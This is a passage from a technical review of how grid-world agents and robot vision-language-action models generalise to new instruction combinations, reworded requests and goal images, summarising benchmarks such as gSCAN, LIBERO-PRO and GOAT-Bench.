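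Systems that separate interpretation from movement have done better. *Improved Compositional Generalization by Generating Demonstrations for Meta-Learning* (2023) reports that a network with separately trained modules for perception, navigation and other parts of the task performs well on both adverb tests. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023) uses GPT-3 to turn the instruction into logical facts, and a logic program then works out the actions. One of the GPT-3 models misinterpreted 17 of 1,000 instructions in the ordinary test, but the plan was correct whenever the interpretation was. However, the logic program supplies the rules for how to act, so this system does not have to learn them from demonstrations.

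Qiu and colleagues also added instructions that identify the target by its position relative to another object, such as "a blue square north of a red circle". The Transformer handled new pairings of target and reference object in 95% of cases. It scored 59% on targets directly north of the reference object when training had left these out, and 50% on targets to the south-west when training had left those out. Removing the attention between words and grid raised both scores to about 87% but lowered the score on yellow square targets from 50% to 11%, and no version did well on every test. The later benchmark ReaSCAN, which *Can LLM find the green circle?* (2023) uses to test language models, includes longer chains of clauses as well as new combinations of attributes.

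The Transformer also needed a lot of data to do well. On most tests, its accuracy fell sharply when Qiu and colleagues used less than about 40% of the 360,000 training examples, or 144,000. They then removed a noun, a colour and an adverb from the language, which left about 110,000 examples, and the network needed more than 80% of those. That is still fewer examples in total, but a network that learned each word's contribution efficiently should need far fewer for such a small vocabulary.

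### Plants need water

Following a new combination can also require a fact about the world that the agent had no chance to learn in training. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* tests this with agents called IMAGINE in a simple 2D world of animals, plants, furniture and supplies. An agent sets its own goals, and after each episode a program describes what the agent achieved. The agent uses these descriptions to learn a policy and a reward function that checks whether a final state satisfies a sentence.

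The researchers measured generalisation on the 64 goals, out of 256 achievable ones, that the program never described. Some of these goals only recombined familiar words. For example, an agent that had learned to grow flies and to grasp other things could also "grasp any fly". Agents did very well on such goals without practice, but they failed on goals that contained "flower", a word they had never encountered.

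More than two-thirds of the held-out goals involve growing plants. In training, the agents had learned to grow animals by bringing them either food or water, and they had learned the names of plants by grasping them, so every word in "grow any cactus" was familiar. But plants in this world grow only with water, and no description contained that fact. The agents brought food and water equally often, so their success rate could not exceed about 50%, and the same limit would apply to a network that combined the words perfectly.

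The agents overcame this by practising new goals that IMAGINE builds from known sentences. It finds sentences that differ in a single word and treats the differing words as interchangeable. From "grasp red lion", "grow red lion" and "grasp green tree", it can build "grow green tree". The learned test already works for this goal because it only has to detect that the tree has become larger, so it rewards the agent for bringing water but not for bringing food. The agents gradually switched to water, and average success on the 64 held-out goals rose from 51% to 76% without any new descriptions from the program.

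Swapping words also produces impossible goals, such as "grow red lamp". These didn't prevent the improvement, but adding many random strings of words did. When agents could practise only half of the new goals, success improved about as much on similar goals they hadn't practised.

The network's design was crucial. The successful agents applied one shared network to each object separately. Agents whose policy processed the whole scene at once reached 17% on held-out goals without practice and 15% with it. Poor generalisation was only part of their problem, because they succeeded on only 40% of the training goals, compared with 95% for the object-by-object design. Both designs received the same sentences, so language goals alone don't explain IMAGINE's success.

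### Learning a reward instead of a policy

IMAGINE's test for growth transferred to plants better than its policy did, because a growing plant looks much like a growing animal but must be made to grow in a different way. In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) built a method around this kind of difference. For an instruction such as "go to the fruit bowl", the reward for being near a fruit bowl can be the same in every house even though the route changes.

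They worked with 76 simulated house layouts and 1,413 tasks. Some asked the agent to go somewhere, and others to move an object from one place to another. Their method learns the reward from demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would make the demonstrated behaviour optimal. At each training step, it changes the weights θ of the reward network r in the direction

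Σ [ρ_D(s, a) − ρ_θ(s, a)] ∇_θ r_θ(o(s), a, ℓ),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. Here ρ_D is how often the demonstrations take action a in state s, and ρ_θ is how often the best policy under the current reward does so. The reward therefore rises for whatever the demonstrators do more often than that policy. It depends on the instruction ℓ and on the view o(s), but not on the agent's coordinates, so the same reward network can work in another house.

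For comparison, Fu and colleagues trained a policy of similar design to map the view and the instruction directly to the best action. The table gives success rates in percent. "New tasks" are new combinations of objects and places in houses from the training set.

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence to policy | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 |
| Sentence to reward, then exact planning | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
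| Sentence to reward, then trial and error | 8.0 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| The same, with extra guidance from a map | 12.9 | 14.1 | 14.9 |

The reward scored 36.4% and the policy 8.5%, but the two methods were tested under different conditions. The exact planner had complete knowledge of each new house and worked out the best route, while the policy had to act immediately on what it saw. The policy had also learned the training tasks poorly, so failure to generalise only partly explains its low score in new houses. Neither method had to recognise objects from raw pixels, because every object in the images was labelled.

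When Fu and colleagues replaced the planner with an agent that learned from the reward by deep Q-learning, success in new houses dropped to 8.0%, about the same as for the policy. Extra rewards for getting closer to the goal raised it to 14.9%, but calculating them requires the same complete knowledge of the house.

Exploration caused much of the difficulty. Without the extra guidance, even a second reward network trained directly on the true rewards led to only 9.2% success in new houses. With guidance, it reached 57.5%, compared with 14.9% for the reward learned from demonstrations. Fu and colleagues suggest that the demonstration-based reward contains small errors that hardly affect a planner but mislead an agent that hasn't yet found the large reward at the goal.

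An agent with a transferable reward must therefore still plan or learn again in each new house, which takes time and could be unsafe for a real robot. LOReL avoids retraining by planning with a network that predicts the results of actions, but that network must be accurate in the new setting. Another option is to translate the sentence into a target state and give that state to a policy that can already reach such states.

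### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still working on getting agents to follow new combinations of words, which the survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the open challenge in turning verbal goals into action. The survey suggests studying the problem in isolation with BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks from 2018. No single success rate describes current performance, because recent experiments differ in what they exclude from training to use as a test, and some don't exclude anything.

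*PriorZero* (2026), for example, combines a language model with an agent that learns to predict its environment. It reaches an average return of 0.82 across 18 BabyAI levels, compared with 0.79 for a similar agent without the language model. Both agents trained on the levels they were tested on, so the scores show that one agent can learn many kinds of instruction, but not whether it can follow combinations of words left out of training.

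*DAIL* (2025) uses a design closer to the example with 90 instructions. The researchers reset one BabyAI level a million times and obtained over 5,500 different instructions, such as "put the green key behind you next to a box". Learning each one separately would be very inefficient. They train on recordings that cover only some of these instructions and test on the rest.

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) removes the need for a network to discover how the parts combine. It expresses tasks in a formal language whose basic statements cover facts such as whether a drawer is open. The system learns to recognise these facts from a limited set of labelled recordings, and the structure of the language determines how they combine. One task is to visit six objects, first the red ones, then the blue, then the green. The system generates its own reward for such a task, and the agent then learns the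 task by reinforcement learning. The agent therefore still has to practise new combinations, as it did in the work of Fu and colleagues, and a user's ordinary sentence would first have to be translated into the formal language.

The training signal may matter as well. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) found that language models handled new combinations better when they were rewarded for the final answer than when they were trained to copy a correct answer piece by piece. The gSCAN networks learned by copying every action, so rewarding them for the outcome instead might help them with unfamiliar sequences of movements, provided they could find successful sequences to learn from.

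Researchers have begun to test large robot models on recombined instructions too. *Correcting WHERE, Preserving HOW* (2026) takes simulated tasks from a robot's training and changes one element at a time, such as the object to pick up or the place to put it.

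## Do large robot models act on the words in their instructions?

Large robot models often depend less on their instructions than one would expect from their success rates. In simulated tests from 2025 and 2026, several well-known models did the task they had practised in a scene even when told to do a different one. Others responded to an object's name but reached for where it had been during training. A major cause is training data with only one task per scene. New training methods have raised success rates on unfamiliar requests, but these remain far below the rates on familiar ones.

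### What a robot model inherits

The pretrained vision-language model in a VLA can already find a named object in a picture. Developers usually add a network that produces movements, called the action expert, and train the combination on robot demonstrations. No robot dataset covers every object that people might mention, but the pretraining images and text cover far more of them. Developers hoped that a robot trained to lift cans and mugs could also lift a bottle of salad dressing on request, because the pretrained model could already identify the bottle from its name.

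Robot training can damage this knowledge. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) moved an object and checked whether the network's attention from the object's name moved with it. They tested π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, along with PaliGemma, the vision-language model that all three build on. The attention followed the object in PaliGemma and π0.5 but not in π0 or π0-FAST, where the link had already weakened during general robot training, before fine-tuning for the test tasks.

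### Two scenes, two tasks

A policy may not need to find the object named in an instruction, even if it still can. Suppose a robot arm learns to pick up blocks on the 3×3 grid from two equally large sets of recordings. In scene A, the red block is at c1, the green block is at a3, and the instruction is always "pick up the red block". In scene B, the red block is at b2, the green block is at c3, and the instruction is always "pick up the green block". The correct first movement is towards c1 in scene A and towards c3 in scene B.

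The loss in behavioural cloning is the negative log of the probability that the policy assigns to the demonstrated action. A policy π(a | v, ℓ) that uses the instruction ℓ to find the block in the image v can reach a loss of 0. A policy p(a | v) that takes the vision shortcut, ignoring the instruction and reaching for c1 in scene A and c3 in scene B, can also reach a loss of 0. If a user asks for the red block in scene B, this second policy picks up the green one.

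We can now add a third set of the same size, in which scene A is paired with "pick up the green block" and the arm reaches for a3. A policy that ignores the instruction can do no better in scene A than give c1 and a3 a probability of one half each. Its loss is then log 2, or 0.69, on two-thirds of the recordings, and its average loss is 0.46. The policy that uses the instruction still has a loss of 0, so training now favours it.

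The third pairing still leaves a shortcut. The word "red" occurs only with scene A, so a policy that goes to c1 whenever the instruction contains "red" fits all three sets perfectly. Given "red" in scene B, that policy would reach for an empty cell.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, put the general point as a limit on how much the instruction can tell a policy about the action:

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v).

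The left side is the information that the instruction and the action share given the image, and H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains given the image. *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the left side also equals the extra loss of the best policy that ignores instructions. In the example, H(ℓ | v) is 0 with two sets of recordings and 0.46 with three.

The limit shows that a policy can ignore the instruction with almost no penalty, but not that training will produce such a policy. Xu and colleagues argue that training favours such a policy because it is simpler. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) add in *When Vision Overrides Language* that a typical input contains dozens of language tokens and hundreds or thousands of image tokens.

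### Robots trained without instructions

Lian and colleagues trained and tested a vision-language-action (VLA) model without instructions. On 24 tabletop tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, it succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained and tested with instructions.

They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks in four groups of ten. The table gives success rates in percent.

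| LIBERO group | With instructions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
| Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |

In the first three groups, each scene has only one task. The ten Goal tasks share a single scene, so a robot without instructions has to guess, and its 9.8% success rate is close to the 10% expected by chance. The 97.4% result shows that an ordinary VLA learns to use instructions when its training data require it.

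In the third experiment, Lian and colleagues trained on more varied recordings of real robots. The model's error on the training data was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them, which they interpret as a sign that varied data also contains visual shortcuts. But in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look different from the recordings, the model without instructions almost never succeeded, while the model with instructions had a 55.2% success rate. This experiment is weaker evidence than the first two because training without instructions raised the error by about 60%.

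A model trained without instructions shows that the tasks don't require them, but a model trained with instructions may still use them. Fang and colleagues therefore removed the instruction from models of the second kind only at test time. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of the open-source model OpenVLA, from 96.9% to 51.7% for π0.5, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for π0. The models differ in how much they depend on the instruction, although some of the loss may come from the blank instruction, which was not in their training data.

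### New requests in familiar scenes

LIBERO's standard test repeats the training tasks with slightly shifted objects, so it cannot distinguish a policy that follows instructions from one that recognises scenes. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that a high score on this test can be misleading. A robot told to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket made nearly the same movement when the bottle was replaced with a can of soup, when it was removed, and when the instruction was changed to "xxx". A model that could separately put a bowl on the stove and turn on the stove failed when one instruction asked for both.

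Their benchmark changes the objects, their positions, the wording, the task or the surroundings. The most informative tests are swapping the objects' positions while keeping the instruction the same, and changing which object the instruction names while keeping the scene the same. Xu and colleagues report that OpenVLA and π0 scored 0% on both. Averaged over the four task groups, π0.5 scored 21% when objects swapped places and 1% when the instruction named another object.

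*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 10,030 variations of LIBERO tasks, including new camera angles, lighting and wordings. One rewording of "push the plate" begins "propel the flat surface used for holding food". Across ten models, rewording lowered success by an average of 25 percentage points. Only new backgrounds lowered it less. OpenVLA-OFT lost only 16 points, but this doesn't show that it understood the instructions. It did about as well on the Object tasks when Fei and colleagues removed the instruction completely, and its success fell almost to zero when they asked for a different object.

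High scores on reworded instructions may therefore not show that a model acts on the words. In October 2026, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 91.2% on the language part of the benchmark and 87.8% overall. *RoboSeed* (2026) reported 83.9% and 80.0% for another model, and cautioned that such results do not show that a model understands all language variations. Xu and colleagues note that the benchmark never changes what the robot is supposed to achieve, so a policy that only recognises the scene can still do well.

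Fang and colleagues designed 50 tasks to test whether a robot follows a new instruction or carries out the scene's original task. Each one gives a new but feasible instruction in a LIBERO scene. On average, π0.5 completed the instructed task in 13.2% of attempts and the original task in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. When the researchers removed the original task's object from 15 of the scenes, π0.5's success rate on the new instructions there rose from 24% to 54%. Part of the problem is thus that the presence of a familiar object keeps the robot from following instructions it could otherwise carry out.

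### A name that recalls a place

Some models have learned the other shortcut in the grid example, where the word "red" leads to c1. Zhang and colleagues tested six VLAs in scenes where the two shortcuts lead to different places. When the instruction named a new object in a familiar scene, OpenVLA-OFT and two other models went to the location from the scene's original task. The three π models usually went to where the requested object had stood in its own training scene. The instruction therefore affected where the π models went, but they usually went to a remembered location instead of to the object in the current image.

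In π0.5, this happened even though attention from the object's name followed the object. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues blocked connections inside the network. The instruction can influence the movement directly, or through the image by marking the part that shows the named object. They tested π0.5 in 200 attempts with moved objects and left out cases where a remembered location could explain a correct reach.

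| Connection blocked | Reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| None | 29 of 200 |
| Instruction to image | 0 of 200 |
| Instruction to movement | 64 of 200 |

π0.5 therefore does look for the named object, but the direct connection often overrides the result. When the objects stood in their usual places, blocking the direct connection still left 199 correct reaches out of 200. This explains why the standard test hides the problem, since both connections lead to the same place there.

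### Remedies

The grid example suggests collecting more than one task per scene. Lian and colleagues recommend this as the long-term solution, but recording the extra demonstrations is expensive. *CAST* instead generates the missing movements with another policy. *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) keeps the image, changes the instruction, and trains the policy to predict an action that reflects the requested skill, using demonstrations of that skill in other scenes.

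*LangForce* changes the training objective and keeps the existing data. It adds the term

log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v),

which is large when the action makes the instruction easier to guess than the image alone does. In scene A with two possible tasks, an arm moving towards a3 reveals that the instruction mentioned the green block. If every scene has one task, the image already reveals the instruction, and with perfect estimates the term is 0 whatever the robot does. The method therefore still needs some ambiguity in the data.

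*LangForce* raised success from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa, from 55.2% to 66.5% in SimplerEnv and from 97.4% to 99.4% on LIBERO's Goal tasks. In SimplerEnv, the modified network without the new objective reached 57.5%, so most of that gain came from the objective. A real arm that had trained on green, blue and yellow blocks picked up a red one in 9 of 30 attempts, compared with 2 for the same model without *LangForce* and 7 for π0.5.

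Xu and colleagues trace the shortcut to the action expert. The action expert starts with random weights and learns from recordings that pair hundreds of images with a single sentence, so it learns to rely on the images. Its errors also distort the language knowledge in the vision-language model. Their method, *APT*, first trains the action expert on images and movements without any instructions, while the vision-language model stays fixed. It then adds the instructions and new layers and trains everything together.

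The first stage deliberately trains a policy that ignores language. Xu and colleagues argue that the second stage can then reduce the loss only by using the instruction. But their derivation limits this reduction to H(ℓ | v), the same small amount as in ordinary training, so the theory does not fully explain why two stages should work better.

The experiments are more convincing. In a simulated pick-and-place test with several objects per scene, the same network picked up and placed unseen objects in 56% of attempts after one stage of training and 84% after two. When the surroundings were also unfamiliar, success rose from 34% to 58%. π0.5 succeeded in 70% of attempts with unseen objects and 50% when the surroundings were unfamiliar too. On a real robot, *APT* succeeded with unseen objects in 17 of 20 attempts and π0.5 in 11. When one instruction joined two familiar tasks, π0.5 almost always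 failed, usually because it tried to put every object into the box from the first task.

The next table averages the *LIBERO-PRO* results that Xu and colleagues report over the four task groups. It gives success rates in percent.

| Policy | Objects swap places | Instruction names another object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21 | 1 |
| *LangForce* | 7 | 21 |
| *APT* | 27 | 28 |

*LangForce* follows new requests better than π0.5 but does worse when objects are moved. Xu and colleagues suspect that LangForce relies too heavily on language. The results of blocking connections in π0.5 suggest a more specific explanation, that strengthening an instruction's whole influence also strengthens the influence of remembered locations. Fang and colleagues' proposed remedy may have the same weakness. It predicts an action with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference, which raised π0.5's success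 on their 50 tasks from 13.2% to at most 21.7%.

Zhang and colleagues instead strengthen the connection through the image and suppress the direct one while π0.5 generates its movements, without further training. On *LIBERO-PRO*'s Object tasks with moved objects, the success rate rose from 16.6% to 40.8%.

### New wordings of old tasks

A robot can also fail because it doesn't recognise a familiar request in new words. Yin and Zhang (2026) studied this in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, using the ten Goal tasks, where recognising the scene isn't enough to identify the task. They trained policies on one wording per task and tested them in 4,092 attempts with other wordings.

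The policies retained more of the meaning than one would expect from their success rates. When an instruction was reworded, the movement predicted by VLA-Adapter, a small VLA, was closest to the movement for the correct task in 67.5% of cases, compared with 10% by chance. When the researchers replaced the features entering the last block of its action network with those from the original wording, success rose from 60% to 96%. They conclude that the action network performs poorly after small shifts in features, which arise when the model processes the wording together with a changing image.

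Their remedy encodes the instruction separately with T5, a pretrained text model that never sees the image, and trains a new action expert to use this encoding. VLA-Adapter and SmolVLA, another small model, receive only the sentence "perform the task" through their original language input. π0.5 still receives the real instruction there because it already handles new wordings fairly well.

| Model | Original wording, before | New wordings, before | New wordings, after |
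|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 72.0% | 4.5% | 49.1% |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.8% | 70.9% |
| π0.5 | 93.0% | 73.6% | 75.6% |

A policy can succeed by matching each sentence to one of ten tasks it has practised, so these gains are not evidence that the robots can follow requests for new tasks.

### Do goal images escape the shortcut?

A goal image can be as predictable from the starting scene as a sentence. If every recording from scene A ends with the red block in the gripper, the final image adds little to the first, and the same limit applies with g in place of ℓ. Hindsight relabelling alone does not solve this. All the goals taken from one recording lie along the same path and share the same demonstrated first action, so a policy that ignores the goal still fits the data. The data needs recordings that pass through similar states and then diverge, as happens when people play freely with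 the objects.

Training probably pushes a model to use a goal image more than a sentence, at least for the final placement of objects. The image shows exactly where each object ends up, which can vary between recordings that share a sentence, so it is harder to predict from the current image.

The direct test would be to remove or swap the goal image while keeping the scene the same, but none of the studies discussed here does this. *LA4VLA* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead changed the current camera image and kept the instruction. It trained a small VLA on short movements such as lowering an object. The model moved in the instructed direction in 98% of cases with the usual image, 63% with no image, and 35% with an image from a recording of the opposite movement, where chance would give 50%. The current camera image can therefore override an instruction, but it remains open whether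 it can also override a goal image.

The existing evidence on whether policies act on goal images is indirect. LOReL's goal-image agent matched the arm's position, but its planner chose actions by comparing them with the goal image, so the image necessarily affected its behavior. RT-Sketch's goal-image policy could have ignored the image. Its retries in cluttered scenes suggest that it did not, although it often failed to turn a can upright. π0.7's tests against dataset bias are related, but their subgoal images accompany a sentence. A more decisive experiment would train a goal-image policy on LIBERO's one-task scenes, then test it in a familiar scene with a goal image showing a different object in the basket.

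## Which works better when the same task is given both ways?

Neither form of goal works better in every comparison. Goal images clearly outperformed language instructions in early tests on simulated and real robot arms. A later method did slightly better with sentences, mainly on tasks with several steps. When robots search a house for an object, a description and a photograph usually give similar results. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the training data and in how much of the solution the image reveals.

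### The early lead for images

*Octo* (Ghosh, Walke and colleagues, 2024) is an open-source robot policy trained by behavioural cloning on about 800,000 recordings from 25 datasets. It accepts either an instruction or a goal image. A pretrained language model encodes the instruction, a few network layers encode the images, and the same transformer chooses the movements in both cases. During training, the goal image is a random later frame of the recording. Training also hides the instruction or the goal image at random, so the policy learns to work with only one of them.

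On tasks with WidowX, a small robot arm, Octo had a "25% higher success rate" with goal images than with instructions. Ghosh and colleagues don't say whether this difference is relative or in percentage points. It seems more likely to be in points, because they also write that Octo, which averaged 72%, outperformed a baseline that averaged 20% by 52%. The instruction tests on this arm covered two tasks, putting a carrot on a plate and an eggplant in a pot, with ten attempts each. If the image tests were the same size, 25 points would be five attempts out of 20.

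The Octo paper suggests that goal images may work better than language instructions because an image gives more information about how to achieve the task, and because only 56% of the training data has instructions. Octo always trains on goal images for the remaining 44%. If training hides the image and the instruction equally often in the labelled part, 72% of all training examples use an image and 28% use a sentence.

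In the same paper's tests of design choices, a smaller version of Octo averaged higher on instructions (85%) than on goal images (80%). However, these averages don't show which form is better, because the tasks were different and the ones with goal images involved objects that the training data for this arm did not include.

A year earlier, *MUTEX* (Shah, Martín Martín and Zhu, 2023) had compared more kinds of goal on more tasks. Its policy accepts text, speech, goal images and videos, and learns by behavioural cloning in two stages. The first stage hides parts of the goal, such as a few words, and trains the network to fill them in with the help of the other forms. The second adds a loss that pulls the vectors for every other form towards the vector for the video, which contains the most information.

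Shah and colleagues used 100 simulated tasks from LIBERO and 50 tasks on a real robot, of which they tested five. The table gives success rates in percent for MUTEX and for policies that each learned from one form of goal.

| Goal given as | Separate, simulated | MUTEX, simulated | Separate, real | MUTEX, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text describing the outcome | 41.7 | 50.1 | 52 | 64 |
| Text describing the steps | 39.9 | 53.0 | 48 | 58 |
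| Goal image | 58.7 | 61.6 | 42 | 62 |
| Video demonstration | 62.0 | 63.2 | 52 | 64 |

In simulation, goal images beat text describing the outcome by 17 points with separate policies and by 11.5 points with MUTEX. On the real robot, text was ahead by 10 points with separate policies and by 2 points with MUTEX. Each real-robot figure comes from 50 attempts, so the 2-point lead is a difference of one successful attempt.

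A weak text encoder does not seem to explain the gap in simulation. When Shah and colleagues replaced the encoders in the separate policies with other pretrained ones, text reached 40% to 44% and goal images 59.5%. Training on all forms together helped text more than images in simulation, probably because text had more to gain from being matched to video. MUTEX's text results therefore depend partly on training with pictures.

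Combining the two forms didn't help. With both an image and a sentence, MUTEX succeeded in 59.2% of simulated attempts, slightly less than with the image alone. With all six forms of goal, it reached 60.1%. Shah and colleagues suspect that the policy had already learned during training whatever one form could add to another. A second form also had little to add because MUTEX had trained on every task. Only the wording or picture and the objects' starting positions were new, so in principle either form was enough to identify the task.

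### How TRA links goals across time

Temporal representation alignment (TRA) is the method that did better with instructions than with goal images. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Temporal Representation Alignment* so that a policy trained by behavior cloning could carry out several familiar steps in a row, whether the goal is an image or an instruction. Its encoder φ turns the current state into a vector, and two other encoders, ψ and ξ, do the same for a goal image and an instruction, respectively.

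Each training batch contains many examples. Example i has a state sᵢ, a state sᵢ⁺ from later in the same recording, the recording's last state gᵢ and its instruction ℓᵢ. The first loss aligns the present with the future:

L_time = −Σᵢ log [ exp(φ(sᵢ)·ψ(sᵢ⁺)) / Σⱼ exp(φ(sᵢ)·ψ(sⱼ⁺)) ].

To make this loss small, the encoders must give each state a vector that distinguishes its own future from the others in the batch. The gap between sᵢ and sᵢ⁺ is random and averages about 20 steps, or four seconds on this robot, unless the recording ends first. The second loss, L_task, matches goal images with instructions, much as GRIF's loss does. It has the same form as L_time, with ψ(gᵢ) in place of φ(sᵢ) and ξ(ℓⱼ) in place of ψ(sⱼ⁺).

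Both losses also match in the reverse direction, as in GRIF. The third part is ordinary behavioural cloning, once with ξ(ℓᵢ) as the goal and once with ψ(sᵢ⁺). The main addition to GRIF is therefore L_time.

The two grid recordings from the discussion of stitching show the purpose of L_time. One slides the blue block out of the way, from s to w, and the other moves the red block from w to g. A robot at w has already reached w and will soon reach g, so the loss pulls both ψ(w) and ψ(g) towards φ(w), which makes the two goal vectors similar. Given ψ(g) at s, the policy therefore tends to act as it would for ψ(w), which it has practised, and moves the blue block first. If an instruction describes g, L_task places its vector near ψ(g), so the instruction should have the same effect.

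Myers and colleagues also proved a limit on how much worse such a policy can get when tasks become longer. Suppose that the training recordings have H steps and the new tasks are up to α times as long. Let Err(D) be the policy's average squared error on tasks like those in training, compared with the expert's actions, and Err(D*) its error on the longer tasks. Actions lie between 0 and 1. Then, for α > 1,

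Err(D*) ≤ Err(D) + (α − 1)/(2α) + (α − 2)/(2α),

where the last term counts only if α is above 2. The added error is at most 0.25 for tasks twice as long and 0.63 for tasks four times as long. As α grows, it approaches 1, which is the largest error possible, so the bound offers almost no guarantee for long chains of steps.

The proof relies on several strong assumptions:

- The encoders minimise the losses perfectly.
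- The constant γ, which sets how far ahead sᵢ⁺ tends to be, is above 1 − 1/H. With the value used on the real robot, 0.95, this holds only for recordings shorter than 20 steps.
- In the longer tasks, every state is as likely at one step as at any other. A task that begins with a closed drawer and ends with an open one breaks this assumption.
- The policy acts as if it averaged over waypoints, π(a | s, g) = ∫ π(a | s, w) P(w | g) dw, where P(w | g) is the probability that a trajectory ending at g passed through w.

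The proof relies heavily on the last assumption, which presupposes that the policy breaks a distant goal into nearer ones, so the experiments are better evidence that TRA does this than the proof is. For instructions, the policy must also average over the goals that a sentence could mean, but the added error is the same. The theory gives no reason to expect either form of goal to work better on longer tasks.

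### Thirteen tasks on a real robot

Myers and colleagues tested TRA on a WidowX arm with toy food, cloths, dishes and a drawer. They trained it on over 50,000 recordings with 72,000 annotations, and added five rewordings of each instruction. The tests fell into four groups:

- Three one-step tasks with a drawer were familiar from training, apart from new positions.
- Four tasks repeated similar steps, such as moving several spoons onto plates.
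- Three tasks grouped objects in new ways, with instructions such as "put the food items on the plate".
- Three tasks had dependent steps, such as opening the drawer and then taking out a mushroom.

They gave Octo the same instructions and goal images. The table shows plain averages of the success rates for each task, in percent.

| Tasks | TRA, sentence | TRA, image | Octo, sentence | Octo, image |
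|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 73 | 83 | 40 | 67 |
| Repeated steps | 90 | 93 | 25 | 45 |
| New groupings | 83 | 60 | 7 | 27 |
| Dependent steps | 60 | 43 | 33 | 20 |
| All 13 tasks | 78 | 72 | 26 | 40 |

TRA did better from sentences overall, while Octo did better from images, as it had in 2024. This difference may be partly due to chance. TRA made five to ten attempts at each task, or about 110 for each form of goal, and its 6-point gap is about one standard error. The evidence that sentences worked better for TRA is stronger on new groupings and dependent steps, where it succeeded in 39 of 55 attempts from sentences and 28 of 55 from images. Chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in 20, but that calculation doesn't account for choosing these two groups after seeing the results. Most of Octo's figures come from only five attempts per task.

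The wording of the instructions may explain why sentences worked better on the tasks with dependent steps. The instruction to open the drawer "and then take the mushroom out" lists both steps in order. The goal image shows only a mushroom outside an open drawer, so the robot has to work out that it must open the drawer first. Octo also did better from sentences in this group. But TRA did slightly better from images on one of the group's three tasks, moving a pepper and then sweeping a towel, with 60% against 50%.

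The instructions about new groupings don't list any steps, so a list of steps can't explain their results. The goals TRA trained on are mostly a few seconds away. A picture of three objects in a bowl may therefore look unlike any image it trained on, while "put everything in the bowl" still resembles its training instructions. This is a guess, since the paper reports no test that separates the novelty of the image from the difficulty of the task.

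The other methods suggest that labels also matter. Myers and colleagues trained all of them on the same labelled recordings as TRA, except Octo, whose training data often lacked instructions. The averages below cover all 13 tasks.

| Method | Sentence | Image | Sentence minus image |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRA | 78 | 72 | +6 |
| Cloning, with a separate policy for each form | 31 | 28 | +3 |
| GRIF | 20 | 18 | +2 |
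| AWR | 27 | 35 | −8 |
| Octo | 26 | 40 | −14 |

Images have their largest advantage in Octo, the method with the scarcest labels. Label scarcity doesn't explain every result, because AWR also did better with images. AWR, an offline reinforcement learning method, favours recorded actions after which the state matches the goal more closely. It may measure progress more reliably by comparing two images than by comparing an image with a sentence.

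The training method affected success much more than the form of the goal did. In these tests, GRIF is the same as TRA without the L_time loss. Adding that loss raised success by more than 50 points with both image and sentence goals, while switching from images to sentences changed TRA's average by 6 points.

### Searching a house

*GOAT-Bench* (Khanna, Ramrakhya and colleagues, 2024) tests how well a simulated robot finds objects in an unfamiliar house. In each episode, the robot must find five to ten objects, one after another. A goal can be a category such as "couch", a description such as "a black leather couch next to coffee table", or a photograph of one particular object. The robot succeeds if it stops within a metre of the target.

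One of Khanna and colleagues' agents is a single policy, trained by reinforcement learning for 500 million steps. It encodes all three kinds of goal (categories, descriptions and photographs) with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. With categories seen in training, it found 25.7% of the objects requested by category. Its average over all goals was 16.8%, and each kind of goal makes up about a third of the test, so it must have succeeded on only about 12% of descriptions and photographs combined. Khanna and colleagues suspect that CLIP's vectors don't capture what distinguishes one couch from another.

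Their other agents show how much the result depends on the parts used for each form of goal. One builds a map of the objects it has seen, then uses CLIP to match descriptions and a program that compares small visual details to match photographs. Another switches between three separately trained policies, one for each kind of goal. The map-based agent was about 5 points better on descriptions, but the one with separate policies was about 15 points better on photographs. *GOAT* (2023), an earlier system for real robots, also stores raw images so that it can use CLIP for language and SuperGlue, an image-matching network, for photographs. When such a robot does better with one form, the cause may be a better matching program for that form.

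Later systems rely on large pretrained models and need no training in navigation. *AnyGoal* (2026) sends one robot, or several working together, to explore a house. *CGFM-Nav* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines a map of known objects with estimates of where an unseen object might be, and compares this system with an earlier one, MSGNav. The table gives success rates (%) on *GOAT-Bench*.

| System | Category | Description | Photograph |
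|---|---|---|---|
| AnyGoal, one robot | 54.3 | 34.5 | 37.0 |
| AnyGoal, two robots | 66.0 | 44.0 | 46.4 |
| AnyGoal, three robots | 63.1 | 51.3 | 53.0 |
| MSGNav with GPT-4o | 63.6 | 57.2 | 59.1 |
| MSGNav with Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.6 | 48.4 | 46.6 |
| CGFM-Nav with Qwen3-VL-8B | 72.7 | 61.5 | 53.4 |

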